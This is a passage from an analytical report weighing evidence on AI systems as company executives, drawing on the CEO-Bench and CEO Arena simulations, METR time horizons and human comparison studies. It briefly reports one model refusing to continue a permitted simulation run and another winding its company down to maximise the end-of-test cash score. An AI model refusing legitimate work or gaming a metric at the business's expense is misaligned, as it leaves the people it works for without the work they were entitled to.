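The formula also assumes that each company's result is independent of the others, which is doubtful when the same model runs them all. If the model misreads a rise in interest rates, it may do so at every company, and adding companies won't average the mistake out. Suppose the effect of such shared luck on the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Detecting a one-point difference over five years then takes about 460 companies per group. The number might be somewhat lower if a single model is more consistent from company to company than a collection of different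 people. If the standard deviation of the shared luck is above 0.36 points, no number of companies is enough, and the researchers have to repeat the trial in other years.

### Years of consequences and hours of work

An AI that stops maintaining machines and cancels research will look good for a year. Bandiera and colleagues found that productivity did not improve until the third year after a company appointed a coordinating executive. Quigley and Graffin found that the CEO effect rose slightly when they matched executives with results one year later, but fell substantially at two and three years. Part of that fall is expected, because a long delay credits executives with their successors' results. Since the findings on timing differ so much, evaluators should decide in advance which years count and keep tracking the company's results after the AI has left.

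The same problem arises when a simulation has a known last day. An AI graded on its final cash has no reason to leave a healthy company behind. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run in CEO-Bench ended with $11.3 million and no customers. Winding the company down may have been a sensible way to play, but the score would have been a better test of an executive if it had included the company's value to its next owner.

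The best-known measure of how long a task AI can manage covers much shorter periods. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which an AI fails half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put it at around 50 minutes for the leading models of early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

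The chief executives whom Porter and Nohria tracked worked 27 hours in less than three weekdays. Three years of their weekdays come to roughly 7,000 hours. Getting from 27 hours to that figure would take eight more doublings, or about two and a half years at the current rate.

But METR's horizon measures how difficult a single task is, not how long an AI can work alone, so a 7,000-hour horizon would not mean that AI could run a company for three years. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks. Its example of a long task is debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault. Some of an executive's work is like this. But a programmer often learns within minutes whether a repair worked, while an executive who builds a factory may wait years to learn that it was a mistake.

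METR also cautions that its tasks are self-contained, so the times it records for humans are closer to those of a new recruit than of someone who knows the business. It adds that most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. A 50% success rate would also be too low for someone who decides whether to close factories.

The trend seems solid, but the exact horizons are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier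 for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. It is therefore risky to assume that each of the next eight doublings will be like the last.

Progress on judgement is harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But within a year, the newest models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this work. Choosing what to test is probably closer to an executive's work than debugging is, so a board should watch this result at least as closely as the 27-hour figure.

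### One bad task can sink a company

Many tests score an AI on each task separately and then average the scores. This average can favor the candidate who is more likely to bankrupt the company. Suppose an AI handles 98% of decisions well in five of an executive's six tasks and 80% in the sixth, which is keeping enough cash to pay the company's debts. Its average is 95%, while a human candidate who handles 94% well in all six tasks averages 94%. Suppose also that each year brings one decision about cash that will bankrupt the company if the executive gets it wrong. The company then has a 73% chance of surviving five years under the human (0.94⁵) and only 33% under the AI (0.8⁵).

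Giving the AI several attempts may not help, because not all of its failures are due to chance. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the time horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of these tasks and failed every time at another third. A company whose AI always fails at one kind of problem will be in trouble whenever that problem comes up.

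An AI executive doesn't have to be good at everything. A weakness matters if failure would badly damage the company and nobody else covers the task. The board could leave managing cash to the finance chief, although Garicano's point about messy jobs applies here, since the finance chief would need to know what the AI planned to spend. Evaluators should publish the score for each task with an estimate of the damage failure would do. They should also have the AI do all the tasks together, because a separate test of managing cash doesn't show whether the AI would notice a shortage while busy with a lawsuit.

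A simulation can't expose weaknesses in skills it doesn't test. In CEO-Bench, an AI's actions include pricing, research, advertising and negotiating with large customers, but not hiring or managing staff. An AI could therefore do very well in CEO-Bench and still be bad at hiring or managing people.

### Do simulation scores predict real results?

A simulation is useful to a board only if it has predictive validity, meaning that executives who score well in it also do well in real companies. AI's record in software gives some reason to doubt that simulation scores would carry over in this way. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original collection, which were less difficult and easier to check. Newsroom America notes, however, that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

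*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the horizons at which models succeed 80% of the time are 33 times as long on benchmarks as in OpenAI's tests on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a broader index of AI ability and, as he discusses, some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, the error would have to be enormous to explain a ratio of 33.

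A simulation could overstate every AI's ability by a factor of 33 and still rank them correctly. That ranking would be enough for a board to choose between two AI systems, but not between an AI and a person, which requires knowing how good the AI actually is.

To check a simulation, researchers could record the scores of a varied group of executives, write down which companies they expect to do best, and wait. Luck in the companies' results will hide part of any relationship. If the simulation scores themselves are precise, the measured correlation is roughly

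measured correlation = true correlation × √[13.7/(13.7 + 32.0/*T*)].

If the true correlation between test scores and real results were 0.6, researchers would measure about 0.33 after one year and 0.50 after five. To detect these correlations with 80% power, they would need about 70 executives after one year or 30 after five. Each AI model counts as one executive, so running it a thousand times still gives researchers only one score to compare with real results. There may be fewer than 30 AI models that differ enough from one another, and even fewer that a company would trust with its business.

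A quicker check would be to have people who already run companies play the simulation. If those with long and successful records scored no better than the rest, the simulation would probably be measuring the wrong thing. Weidmann and colleagues made a similar comparison between store managers' scores on a decision-making test and their stores' sales.

If they did score better, that would be encouraging but would not validate the simulation for AI. Kaplan and colleagues found that candidates who were strong in one respect tended to be strong in most others, so a test of one skill gives some evidence about a person's other skills. METR describes AI's abilities as uneven by comparison. A person who analyses a simulated company brilliantly can probably run a meeting at least tolerably, but the same score from an AI is much weaker evidence that a factory manager would tell it that a machine is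 about to fail.

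## How well do AI agents run simulated companies?

The best AI models can keep a simulated company in business for 500 days and sometimes make it much richer, but they don't do so reliably. A fixed set of instructions outperforms most models. The most detailed evidence comes from CEO-Bench and CEO Arena, neither of which includes human scores.

### A startup with no customers

In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues at Princeton put an AI in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. The score is the cash left after 500 simulated days, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero. The AI runs the company by writing computer programs. These programs can search 19 tables of company records and use 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising or starting a research project.

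Much of the difficulty is that the AI can't directly see what customers want. The simulator has 26 groups of customers, and each customer has a private budget and a minimum quality that rises with the price. Suppose a customer wants a quality of at least 50 at $20 a month and at least 80 at $40. If the product's quality is 60, she subscribes at $20 but not at $40. The AI sees only whether she subscribed. It has to infer what each group wants from many such decisions and from complaints on a simulated social network.

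In simplified form, the number of new customers in a group depends on

reputation × room left in the market × business conditions × (advertising + referrals).

Because these factors multiply, a company whose reputation has halved gets half as many customers from the same advertising and referrals. Reputation depends on how satisfied existing customers have been over time, so if an AI cuts customer support, its advertising may stop working weeks later. It is uncertain how long a research project will take and how much improvement it will bring. Competitors can match 20–50% of the AI's general improvements at a time, though they are slower to copy improvements made for one customer group.

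The AI also loses its conversation history at the start of each simulated week, when the software running it keeps only the instructions and a notes file that the AI edits itself. The AI can follow a year-long plan only if it writes the plan in that file.

### Beaten by a fixed rule

In the July 2026 version of the results, the best run of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ended with $12.6 million, after cash had dropped to about $626,000 by day 30. One of the model's three runs went bankrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol came second, with one run that ended with $11.3 million and two that went bankrupt. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only other model to finish any run above $1 million.

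Three runs on a single seed are too few to show which of these models is safer. If a model goes bankrupt in one of three runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true bankruptcy rate is 1% to 91%.

The fixed rule made $15.8 million. It charges $12, $25 and $55 a month for its three plans and concentrates on a single group of customers. Each day it spends $6,000 improving the product for that group and $750 advertising to them. It never negotiates, offers discounts or does market research.

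The contest was somewhat unfair to the AI models, because Chen and colleagues picked the rule from 24 versions they had tried on the same seed used to test the models. The rule also used the simulator's hidden table to find the best of five advertising channels, while the AI models had to work it out from sales records. In the June version, most models put less than 20% of their advertising into the best channel, so they would have done better by choosing at random. A fairer test would select the rule on some seeds, without using the hidden table, and compare it with the AI models on others.

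Still, the models could also have kept their prices fixed and served one group well. They had far more options than the rule but earned less, which is evidence that they used those options poorly, at least in this market.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that a company could finish with up to about $2.2 billion, but this is a poor yardstick for the $12.6 million. They assume that the company starts all ten research projects on the first day, although the projects cost $9.2 million in total and the company has only $1 million. They multiply their first estimate by 0.49 to allow for such obstacles, but they don't derive that number from any run of the simulator. The rule's $15.8 million is a more useful comparison because a simulated company actually earned it.

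A shorter, 50-day version of the test is also hard to interpret. No model in the July results finished with more cash than it started with. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI is weak even at pursuing short-term goals, but a startup with no customers often has to lose money at first. Fable 5 had lost more than a third of its starting cash by day 30 of its most successful run.

### Results that changed between versions

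The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* described earlier results in which three AI models beat the rule. The July results reversed this important finding.

| | Best run, earlier results | Best run, July results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.2 million | $12.6 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | between $1 million and $11.3 million |
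| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $1 million or less |
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | $15.8 million |

Chen and colleagues do not explain why GPT-5.5's result changed, but the change could be due to luck. GPT-5.5 had gone bankrupt in two of its three earlier runs, and a model that fails two-thirds of the time has a 30% chance of failing three times in a row.

Luck is a less convincing explanation for all three declines together, especially since Opus 4.8 had survived all its earlier runs. Fable 5 is a special case because, according to The Decoder, one of its earlier runs stopped when the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in the other two. The $47.2 million was therefore partly Opus 4.8's work.

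A change in the simulator could have lowered all three scores. The rule's unchanged score doesn't rule this out, because the rule ignores large parts of the simulation, including negotiations with business customers, and a change there would affect only the AI models. Chen and colleagues may also have changed the software that connects the models to the company, or kept the rule's old score without running it again. Until somebody settles the question, the evidence is weak for either conclusion about whether AI beats a simple rule.

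The software that connects a model to the company also affects the results. Chen and colleagues normally use their own simple program for this. When they instead ran Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and Sol through OpenAI's, Codex, both models acted much less often and did worse. The Decoder reported the same pattern for two older models. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the tools' built-in instructions, which were written for programming. Each score therefore describes a model together with its software, and a board that changed the software could find that its AI executive behaved very differently.

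### Eight companies, one market

In CEO-Bench, an AI runs only one company, and its competitors follow a formula. In CEO Arena, which Yan and colleagues published in September 2026, eight AI models run identical companies that sell the same three products for 500 days. Each company starts with $500,000 in cash and $16,000 of inventory. Every week the models set prices, inventory levels and budgets. They can see their rivals' prices but not their accounts.

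On an average day there are about 690 potential purchases. The probability that a customer chooses a particular offer is

attractiveness of the offer ÷ (attractiveness of all offers + attractiveness of buying nothing),

where attractiveness depends on price, quality, service and advertising. Suppose that each company has one offer with an attractiveness of 1, and that buying nothing has an attractiveness of 2. Each company then gets 1/10 of the potential purchases. If one company doubles its attractiveness, its share rises to 2/11, or 18.2%, while each rival's falls to 9.1%. Of the 8.2 percentage points it gains, 6.4 come from rivals and only 1.8 from people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

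Yan and colleagues ran nine line-ups, one with all eight AI models and eight in which a fixed rule replaced a different model each time. Each contestant, including the fixed rule, appeared in eight line-ups, and each line-up played on three seeds, so every contestant has 24 results. The score is final cash plus what the remaining stock would fetch in a quick sale, minus the starting value of $516,000.

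| Contestant | Average score | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $116,940 | 0 of 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,440 | 0 of 24 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,040 | 0 of 24 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,300 | 0 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 1 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | 0 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | 3 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | 3 of 24 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | 9 of 24 |

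Astra made money in all 24 of its markets and Sol in 23. Astra's average return was about 23% over 500 days. It earned less revenue than Sol ($1.46 million against $1.84 million) but kept its costs lower, partly by cutting stock and cancelling capacity it didn't need. When Yan and colleagues repeated all nine line-ups twice on one seed, Astra came first both times, while Sol came third once.

The ranking of the companies behind these models is less informative. Claude Fable 5, which led CEO-Bench, was not tested, so Sonnet 5's poor result shows little about how well Anthropic's best model would have done. AI companies have also released stronger models since September.

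Some of the weaker models left their companies worse off than if they had done nothing. When Yan and colleagues made this comparison on one seed, Sonnet 5 finished about $132,000 behind and Doubao about $338,000 behind. Not every bad result reflects bad business judgement, because the models had a limited number of replies each week, and if one failed to submit its decisions in time, the company carried on with the old ones.

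Some bankruptcies were sudden. On day 105 of one run, Doubao raised its stock targets for two products to 10,000 units each, although the company could deliver only 60 to 200 units a day. The next day the company bought $469,372 worth of stock, which left it with $57.19. It went bankrupt on day 110, 93 cents short, with unsold goods that would have fetched more than $150,000. In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro set development and marketing budgets totaling more than $138,000 a day when the company had about $339,000. The company went bankrupt within three days, before the model could make another decision.

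An ordinary spending limit would have stopped both. Giving an AI complete control of the money makes the test simpler, but few boards would do it. The bankruptcy rates may therefore overstate the danger to a company with normal financial controls. The rates also depend on the simulation. Sol went bankrupt in two of three runs of CEO-Bench but in none of 24 runs of CEO Arena, where the starting cash would cover a company's basic overheads for 1,250 days.

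### One replacement, worked through

The replacements also affected the AIs' rivals. Sol's entry left the market as a whole worse off on average, but Astra's left it better off.

Averaged over three repeats on the first seed, Astra's company finished $129,000 better than the rule's. The seven rivals together finished $170,000 better against Astra than against the rule, so the whole market was $299,000 better off with Astra. Averaged over all three seeds, the market's gain was about $467,000.

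It seems odd that a stronger competitor would be good for its rivals. The accounts from one of these repeats explain how it happened. With Astra in the market, the rivals' combined revenue was $1,983,000 lower, so they did lose business. But they also spent $2,324,000 less, and their remaining stock was worth $25,000 more. In thousands of dollars, the change in their results was

−1,983 + 2,324 + 25 = +366.

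The rivals gained because they wasted less money. Together they still lost money in every market where all eight AI models played, so "raising the market's returns" means that the companies' combined loss was smaller. Well-run rivals would have had little waste to cut, so they would probably have lost customers to Astra without savings to offset the loss.

The effect on rivals also varied a great deal, as the combined results of the seven rivals show.

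| Market | Rivals' gain or loss with Astra instead of the rule | Rivals' gain or loss with Sol instead of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 11 | +$366,000 | −$333,000 |
| Seed 11, first repeat | −$168,000 | −$347,000 |
| Seed 11, second repeat | +$313,000 | −$320,000 |
| Seed 29 | +$519,000 | +$197,000 |
| Seed 47 | +$167,000 | −$528,000 |

Astra helped its rivals on all three seeds in the main runs but hurt them in one repeat of the first seed. Sol's effect was very steady on that seed but changed sign on another. With only three seeds, the evidence that Astra helps rivals and Sol hurts them is suggestive at best.

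On the first seed, Astra also left its rivals a total of $152,000 worse off than taking no action did. This is expected, because a company that never changes its policies is probably easier to compete against than one that follows a reasonable rule. Astra gained enough that the market as a whole was still $77,000 better off.

Yan and colleagues also looked for effects within particular pairs of AIs, such as Sol hurting Sonnet 5. They highlighted the four of 56 pairs in which the average effect over five comparisons was larger than its standard deviation. If no AI consistently affected any other, and the five comparisons were independent, each pair would still meet this criterion about 9% of the time, so about five of the 56 pairs would be expected to meet it by chance. The four pairs are therefore no evidence of consistent effects, and Yan and colleagues rightly say that their criterion is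 only descriptive.

### How simple is a simple rule?

The rule in CEO Arena holds prices at their initial level, keeps fixed amounts of each product in stock, and spends small daily amounts on development and on advertising to mainstream customers. Yan and colleagues chose this rule more carefully than Chen and colleagues chose theirs. They tried each of 24 versions on three seeds against eight other rules and picked the one with the highest average profit, about $72,000. They then ran it on three new seeds, where it earned about $79,000, so the choice evidently didn't depend on quirks of the first three.

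The best version of the rule earned $72,000, but the 24 versions averaged a loss of about $32,000. Only a third made money, and the worst lost $137,000. Doubling the best version's daily spending, with everything else unchanged, cut its earnings to $26,000. The rule is simple, but choosing its settings took some knowledge of the market. A real company can't try 24 policies over the same 500 days and keep the best, so a tuned rule is a harder baseline to beat than its simplicity suggests.

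A rule's score, like an AI's, depends on who else is in the market. Even the winning rule made a profit of about $79,000 against other rules but lost an average of $47,300 against AI models, although it had one fewer competitor, which should have made things easier. The AI models were apparently tougher opponents, perhaps because some of them cut prices and spent heavily even when this ruined them.

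### Other simulated businesses

Other simulations give the AI a narrower job. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, an AI starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Chen and colleagues report that Fable 5 finished with an average of about $5,700 over five runs, or about 11 times the starting money. The task is easier than CEO-Bench in one respect. Once the AI has found good suppliers and products, it can make steady profits by restocking, while in CEO-Bench it has to invest for a long time before it knows whether a strategy works.

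Chen and colleagues also criticise Vending-Bench and its successor for using an AI to play the suppliers, because it can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. An AI may therefore do well because it is good at persuading another AI. CEO-Bench mostly avoids this problem by using formulas to calculate customers' decisions, but the formulas make some tasks artificial in a different way.

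An AI can negotiate well in CEO-Bench by learning when to stop, without understanding anything about the customer. When a business customer rejects an offer, its counter-offers start below the highest price it would accept and move towards that price in each round. If the limit is $100 and the first counter-offer is $60, the next might be $80 and the one after that $90. The customer stops replying if the talks go on too long.

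EnterpriseArena, by Han and colleagues, tests AI as a chief financial officer who must allocate a company's resources under uncertainty. In CoffeeBench, an AI runs a coffee roaster alongside a fixed set of other AI agents. Yan and colleagues note that Market-Bench also measures how unequal and concentrated the market becomes. These tests have different problems and starting points, so their dollar scores are not directly comparable. For example, profits of $5,200 from a vending machine and $11.6 million from a software company do not show that an AI is better at running the software company.

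### What happens when people play

In an older experiment, from 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at Cambridge had 344 students and bank executives run a simulated car company, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the same game. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner, largely because it coped badly with shocks such as the collapse in demand during the pandemic.

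GPT-4o is now so far behind the best models that its score is mostly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it put people and an AI in the same situation and counted dismissal separately from profit.

The newer simulations have harder problems and better models but no human players. Chen and colleagues write that the AI in CEO-Bench faces "the same challenges as a human CEO". That is true of some decisions, such as when to spend cash on growth. But CEO-Bench reduces the product to a single quality score, because the researchers found no reliable way to judge an AI's ideas for changing it. Such ideas are the most important part of the job at Marden, the imaginary toy company. CEO-Bench also leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance. CEO Arena leaves out financing, regulation and the labour market, and its companies can't talk to each other.

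Neither simulation has employees whom the AI must persuade or keep, so the scores give hardly any evidence of how well it coordinates people. They are evidence of how well it sets prices and budgets from incomplete data.

Adding human players would fix only some of this, but it would take fairly little time. In CEO Arena, Yan and colleagues allow each AI up to an hour for each of 72 weekly decisions. A person with the same limit would need at most 72 hours, or about two working weeks. If 20 experienced executives played the same seeds, researchers could at least find out whether Astra's $116,940 is a good result.

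## How well does AI do the separate tasks of leadership?

The whole-company simulations leave out much of an executive's job, including hiring, persuading staff and thinking of new products. Experiments on single tasks cover some of this work and mostly test the task claim. Several of them compare AI with people.

### Moving money between divisions

In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, an AI plays the chief executive of a company with several divisions and decides how much capital to move between them. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing give conflicting advice, partly because each knows something the others don't. Some companies appear in several rounds, and earlier decisions affect their later condition. (The researchers call their test CEO-Bench, but it is unrelated to the startup simulation of the same name.)

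Five models each played 13 scenarios once. A program scored their plans on whether they obeyed the company's limits, weighed all the advice, took account of past decisions and were suitably bold. Sixty of the 65 plans obeyed the limits. The most common fault was moving too little money, which the program found in 21 plans.

The researchers conclude that models which engage more with conflicting advice take more hedged actions, but the models' scores give little reason to see this hedging as a fault. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma scored highest both for weighing advice and for boldness, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.86 across the five models. The boldness score measures whether a move was the right size for the company, so these two models may well have hedged more without hurting their scores.

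The researchers describe two scenarios in detail. In the first, marketing wants to put 20–25% of the company's capital into a fast-growing platform, but the company has only 8.2 months of cash left and its lenders may object. In the second, a shock has shrunk the market of a division the company has been expanding.

| Model | Growing platform: share moved | Score | Shrunken market: share moved | Score |
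|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 85 | 15% | 79 |
| Gemma | 14% | 82 | 11% | 71 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7% | 68 | 22% | 88 |
| Nemotron | 6% | 61 | 19% | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 54 | 3% | 35 |

By the program's standards, hedging was an error in the second scenario but not in the first, where moderate plans scored best. Those standards are open to question. In the first scenario, the technology chief warned that the platform could absorb only six percentage points without new infrastructure. Nemotron moved 6% and scored 61, while Gemma moved 14%, apparently all of it to the platform, and scored 82. A sensible board might have preferred Nemotron's plan because it stayed within the platform's limit.

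The preference for boldness rests partly on the consulting firm McKinsey's analysis of 1,600 companies. Companies that moved more than half of their capital spending between divisions over a decade created much more value than those that moved less. But a company with a promising new division has both a reason to move money and good prospects, so moving the money may not have caused the difference.

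No human played these scenarios, and the advisers couldn't answer questions or argue back. All five models were small or old by 2026 standards. The test is therefore more useful as a guide to examining how an AI handles capital than as evidence of how well the best models would handle it.

### Writing and judging business plans

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, compared AI with entrepreneurs and investors. They took ten business plans from a European startup accelerator, a programme that gives new companies money and advice. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the entrepreneur's description of the problem from each plan and had it write the rest. To make the comparison fairer, they corrected the entrepreneurs' spelling and grammar. Then 250 people with investment experience rated either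 the entrepreneur's version or the AI's version of each plan, chosen at random, without knowing who had written it.

The raters recommended accepting 57% of the entrepreneurs' versions and about 62% of the AI's. The AI's higher ratings came from the plans the accelerator had rejected. On the five it had accepted, the two versions scored about the same. There were 2,500 ratings but only ten business problems, and another ten might have given a different result. An entrepreneur had also noticed each problem before the AI started work.

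In a second study, GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a startup competition, each of which had three to five investors as judges. The AI's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' average. That sounds modest, but the judges often disagreed, with a correlation of only about 0.25 between individuals. If any two judges have a correlation of *r*, one judge's score should have a correlation with the average of *k* others of

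*r*√*k* / √[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

With *r* = 0.25 and *k* = 4, this is 0.38. GPT-3.5 therefore predicted the panel's opinion better than one more investor probably would have. It agreed with the judges most about the plans' finances (0.57) and least about how innovative they were (0.21).

However, investors' opinions are a poor substitute for results. An AI's ratings correlate better with investors' ratings when it repeats their mistakes than when it spots a winner they all missed. Csaszar and colleagues did find that raters preferred the plans the accelerator had accepted, but the accelerator's decisions were also opinions. To find out whether the AI has good judgement, researchers would have to follow the startups for several years.

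### Forecasting

Forecasts are easier to score because they can be checked against what happened. In the summer of 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

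The 2026 result was a statistical tie, but the teams may not have been equally good. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The true gap could be from about 6.5 points in the professionals' favour to 6 points in the bots' favour. Even a 6.5-point gap would be only a third of the gap a year earlier.

Professional human forecasters still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so a company would need to know which bots to trust.

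Another comparison, ForecastBench, tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically tied with the superforecasters. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it extrapolated how they would have done on newer questions.

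Most of these questions are about what will happen, but an executive more often needs to know what will happen if the company does something, such as closing a factory. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reported that about a year earlier the institute had found AI significantly worse at such conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

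Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead an executive. Companies often close factories because demand is falling. An AI could correctly predict that profits will be low if a company closes its factory, even though they would be lower still if the factory stayed open. The executive needs to compare profits under the two choices, but nobody can observe both outcomes in a real company.

Researchers at the institute are therefore using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. The results would show whether an AI that forecasts well can also predict the effects of its own choices, though they might not carry over to business.

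### Interviewing job applicants

The strongest evidence about AI and hiring comes from real jobs, though far more junior ones than a chief executive fills. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment company hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview, along with a test of language and analytical skills, and decided who got an offer.

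*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports that the main comparison, between applicants assigned to a human and those assigned to the AI, covers 53,660 applications. In the human group, 8.70% of applicants received an offer, compared with 9.73% in the AI group. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

The people hired after AI interviews seem to have been at least as good as other hires, so the increase in offers probably didn't come from lower standards. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to still be there a month later. Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in productivity.

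The AI's interviews covered slightly more of the required topics. But part of the gain may have come from having someone other than the interviewer assess the applicant. Recruiters who interviewed applicants also assessed those interviews, whereas recruiters assessing the AI's interviews had never spoken to the applicants. People may judge more generously, or more accurately, when they haven't asked the questions themselves. A third group, with one recruiter interviewing and another assessing, would have tested this.

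Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI interviewer, and those who did tended to have lower test scores. However, 5% of applicants interviewed by the AI ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% of its interviews had technical problems. Jabarian and Henkel disclose that Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company after the study.

They think the AI's main advantage is consistency, which matters when dozens of recruiters interview thousands of people for similar jobs. Consistency is much less useful to a chief executive who appoints one finance chief in five years. People also made the final choice in the experiment, so it is good evidence that AI can collect information about applicants but doesn't show whether it can decide whom to hire.

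### Giving advice to business owners

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues measured how AI advice affected the results of real businesses in an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. A randomly chosen group could ask an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 for advice, while the others received a standard business guide.

The assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 2.5%, which would be hard to detect among small businesses with erratic sales.

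The weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. But according to Columbia Business School, the weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while the stronger owners tended to choose advice that suited their business.

The owners' choice of which advice to follow therefore seems to have determined whether the assistant helped or harmed them. An AI executive acting alone would have to choose among its own ideas, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would choose like the stronger owners or the weaker ones. CEO Arena gives some reason for concern, since some AIs there bankrupted their companies by overspending. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a better model might give less harmful advice, which would help the weaker owners most.

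### Deliberating as a board

Researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School gave human boards and a board of AI chatbots the same business case to discuss. Evaluators rated the boards on eight criteria. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports that the AI board did much better than the human boards on the quality of its decisions, its use of evidence, how fully its members took part and its plans for carrying out decisions. The human boards lost focus, kept returning to the same points and overlooked data. The AI board was weaker at building trust and showing empathy.

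Stern, a columnist for the Institute of Directors, writes that there were six human boards and one AI board. If all seven had been equally good, the AI board would still have had a one in seven chance of coming first. Some of the criteria also suit software unusually well, since a program can easily give every simulated director a turn to speak.

The evaluators judged the discussion and the plan, because no company existed to carry out the plan. Real directors also have to find out what management hasn't told them, whereas a written case contains whatever its author chose to include. The experiment suggests that AI could help a board prepare for a meeting, but it is weak evidence that AI directors would make a company more successful.

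### Working for an AI manager

Experiments on how people respond to AI managers have had contradictory results. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) cites some studies in which AI management reduced motivation and others in which it raised productivity, particularly when workers expected a human boss to be biased. In many earlier experiments, researchers only pretended that an AI was in charge.

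Dong and colleagues tested real AI programs as managers. They had 382 people make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to a human manager, one of two AI managers, or a human manager advised by one of the AIs.

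| Manager | Average pay per round | Fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| Human with AI advice | 26 cents | No clear change |
| AI using rules based on progress in the task | 18 cents | No clear change |
| AI trained on people's ratings of recorded games | 11 cents | Both lower |

If the workers' ratings of their own skill had set their pay, they would have earned about 28 cents a round. The human managers paid about that much, while both AIs paid much less. Workers seemed to take a disappointing rating less personally when it came from the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues warn that this could let companies exploit people without provoking the anger that usually restrains a human boss.

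The finding that workers tolerated the rule-based AI is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimated change in their motivation was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.05. This range includes −0.14, the estimated drop under the harsher AI, so motivation may have fallen just as much under both. The workers were mostly young men playing a game for 40 minutes, and they couldn't talk to their manager or to each other. People who depend on their wages might react differently to a 40% pay cut.

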